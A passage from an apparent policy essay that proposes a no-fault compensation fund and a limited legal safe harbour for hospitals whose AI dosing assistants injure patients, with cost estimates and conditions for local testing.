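A public fund could pay injured patients without a lawsuit. New Zealand compensates treatment injuries this way and largely bars patients from suing for damages. In the United States, Congress set up a no-fault programme for vaccine injuries in 1986, which it funds with a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents.

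A sales tax would raise nothing from a free model, so a fund to compensate patients injured by open-weight models would have to charge hospitals for use. Suppose hospitals request ten million dose recommendations a year, one in 100,000 causes a serious injury, and the average payment is $300,000. The fund would pay out $30 million a year, or $3 per recommendation, plus running costs.

The fund would still have to decide which injuries the model caused, since some patients bleed on the correct dose. The vaccine programme deals with this partly by listing injuries that it presumes a vaccine caused if they appear within a set time of vaccination. A similar list could include a serious bleed soon after an overdose that the model recommended. Under a flat charge, careless hospitals would also pay the same as careful ones. The fund could charge less to hospitals that test and monitor their assistants,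 but it would then need inspectors to check that they do.

### A safe harbour for hospitals that test

Lawmakers could also protect hospitals that test a model on their own patients before using it. *Clinical Domain*, a chapter on AI in academic hospitals, offers some support for this. The Cleveland Clinic used a sepsis warning system in more than 760,000 patient encounters, and the system found 46% more cases than older tools with a tenth as many false alerts. The chapter attributes these results partly to rigorous local testing. More often, hospitals rely on a vendor's accuracy figures and find that they don't hold for their own patients. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from testing, and the system was not a language model.

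Full immunity for a hospital that tested the model properly would go too far. Even 300 test answers without a dangerous error can't rule out an error rate of nearly 1%. At that rate, 5,000 dosing questions a year could produce nearly 50 dangerous answers, and patients injured by them would receive nothing from the hospital. A better rule would protect the hospital from punitive damages, or presume that it took reasonable care unless the patient proved otherwise. Lawmakers could also create a no-fault fund to pay injured patients whether or not the hospital is liable.

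To qualify for protection, the hospital should have to test the version of the model its doctors use, include higher-risk patients in the test, tell its doctors the results, and check a sample of the model's answers after launch. Each change to the model would require another test. The law would need to allow a short period for retesting, because some hospitals would put off installing a correction if they lost protection the moment they installed it.
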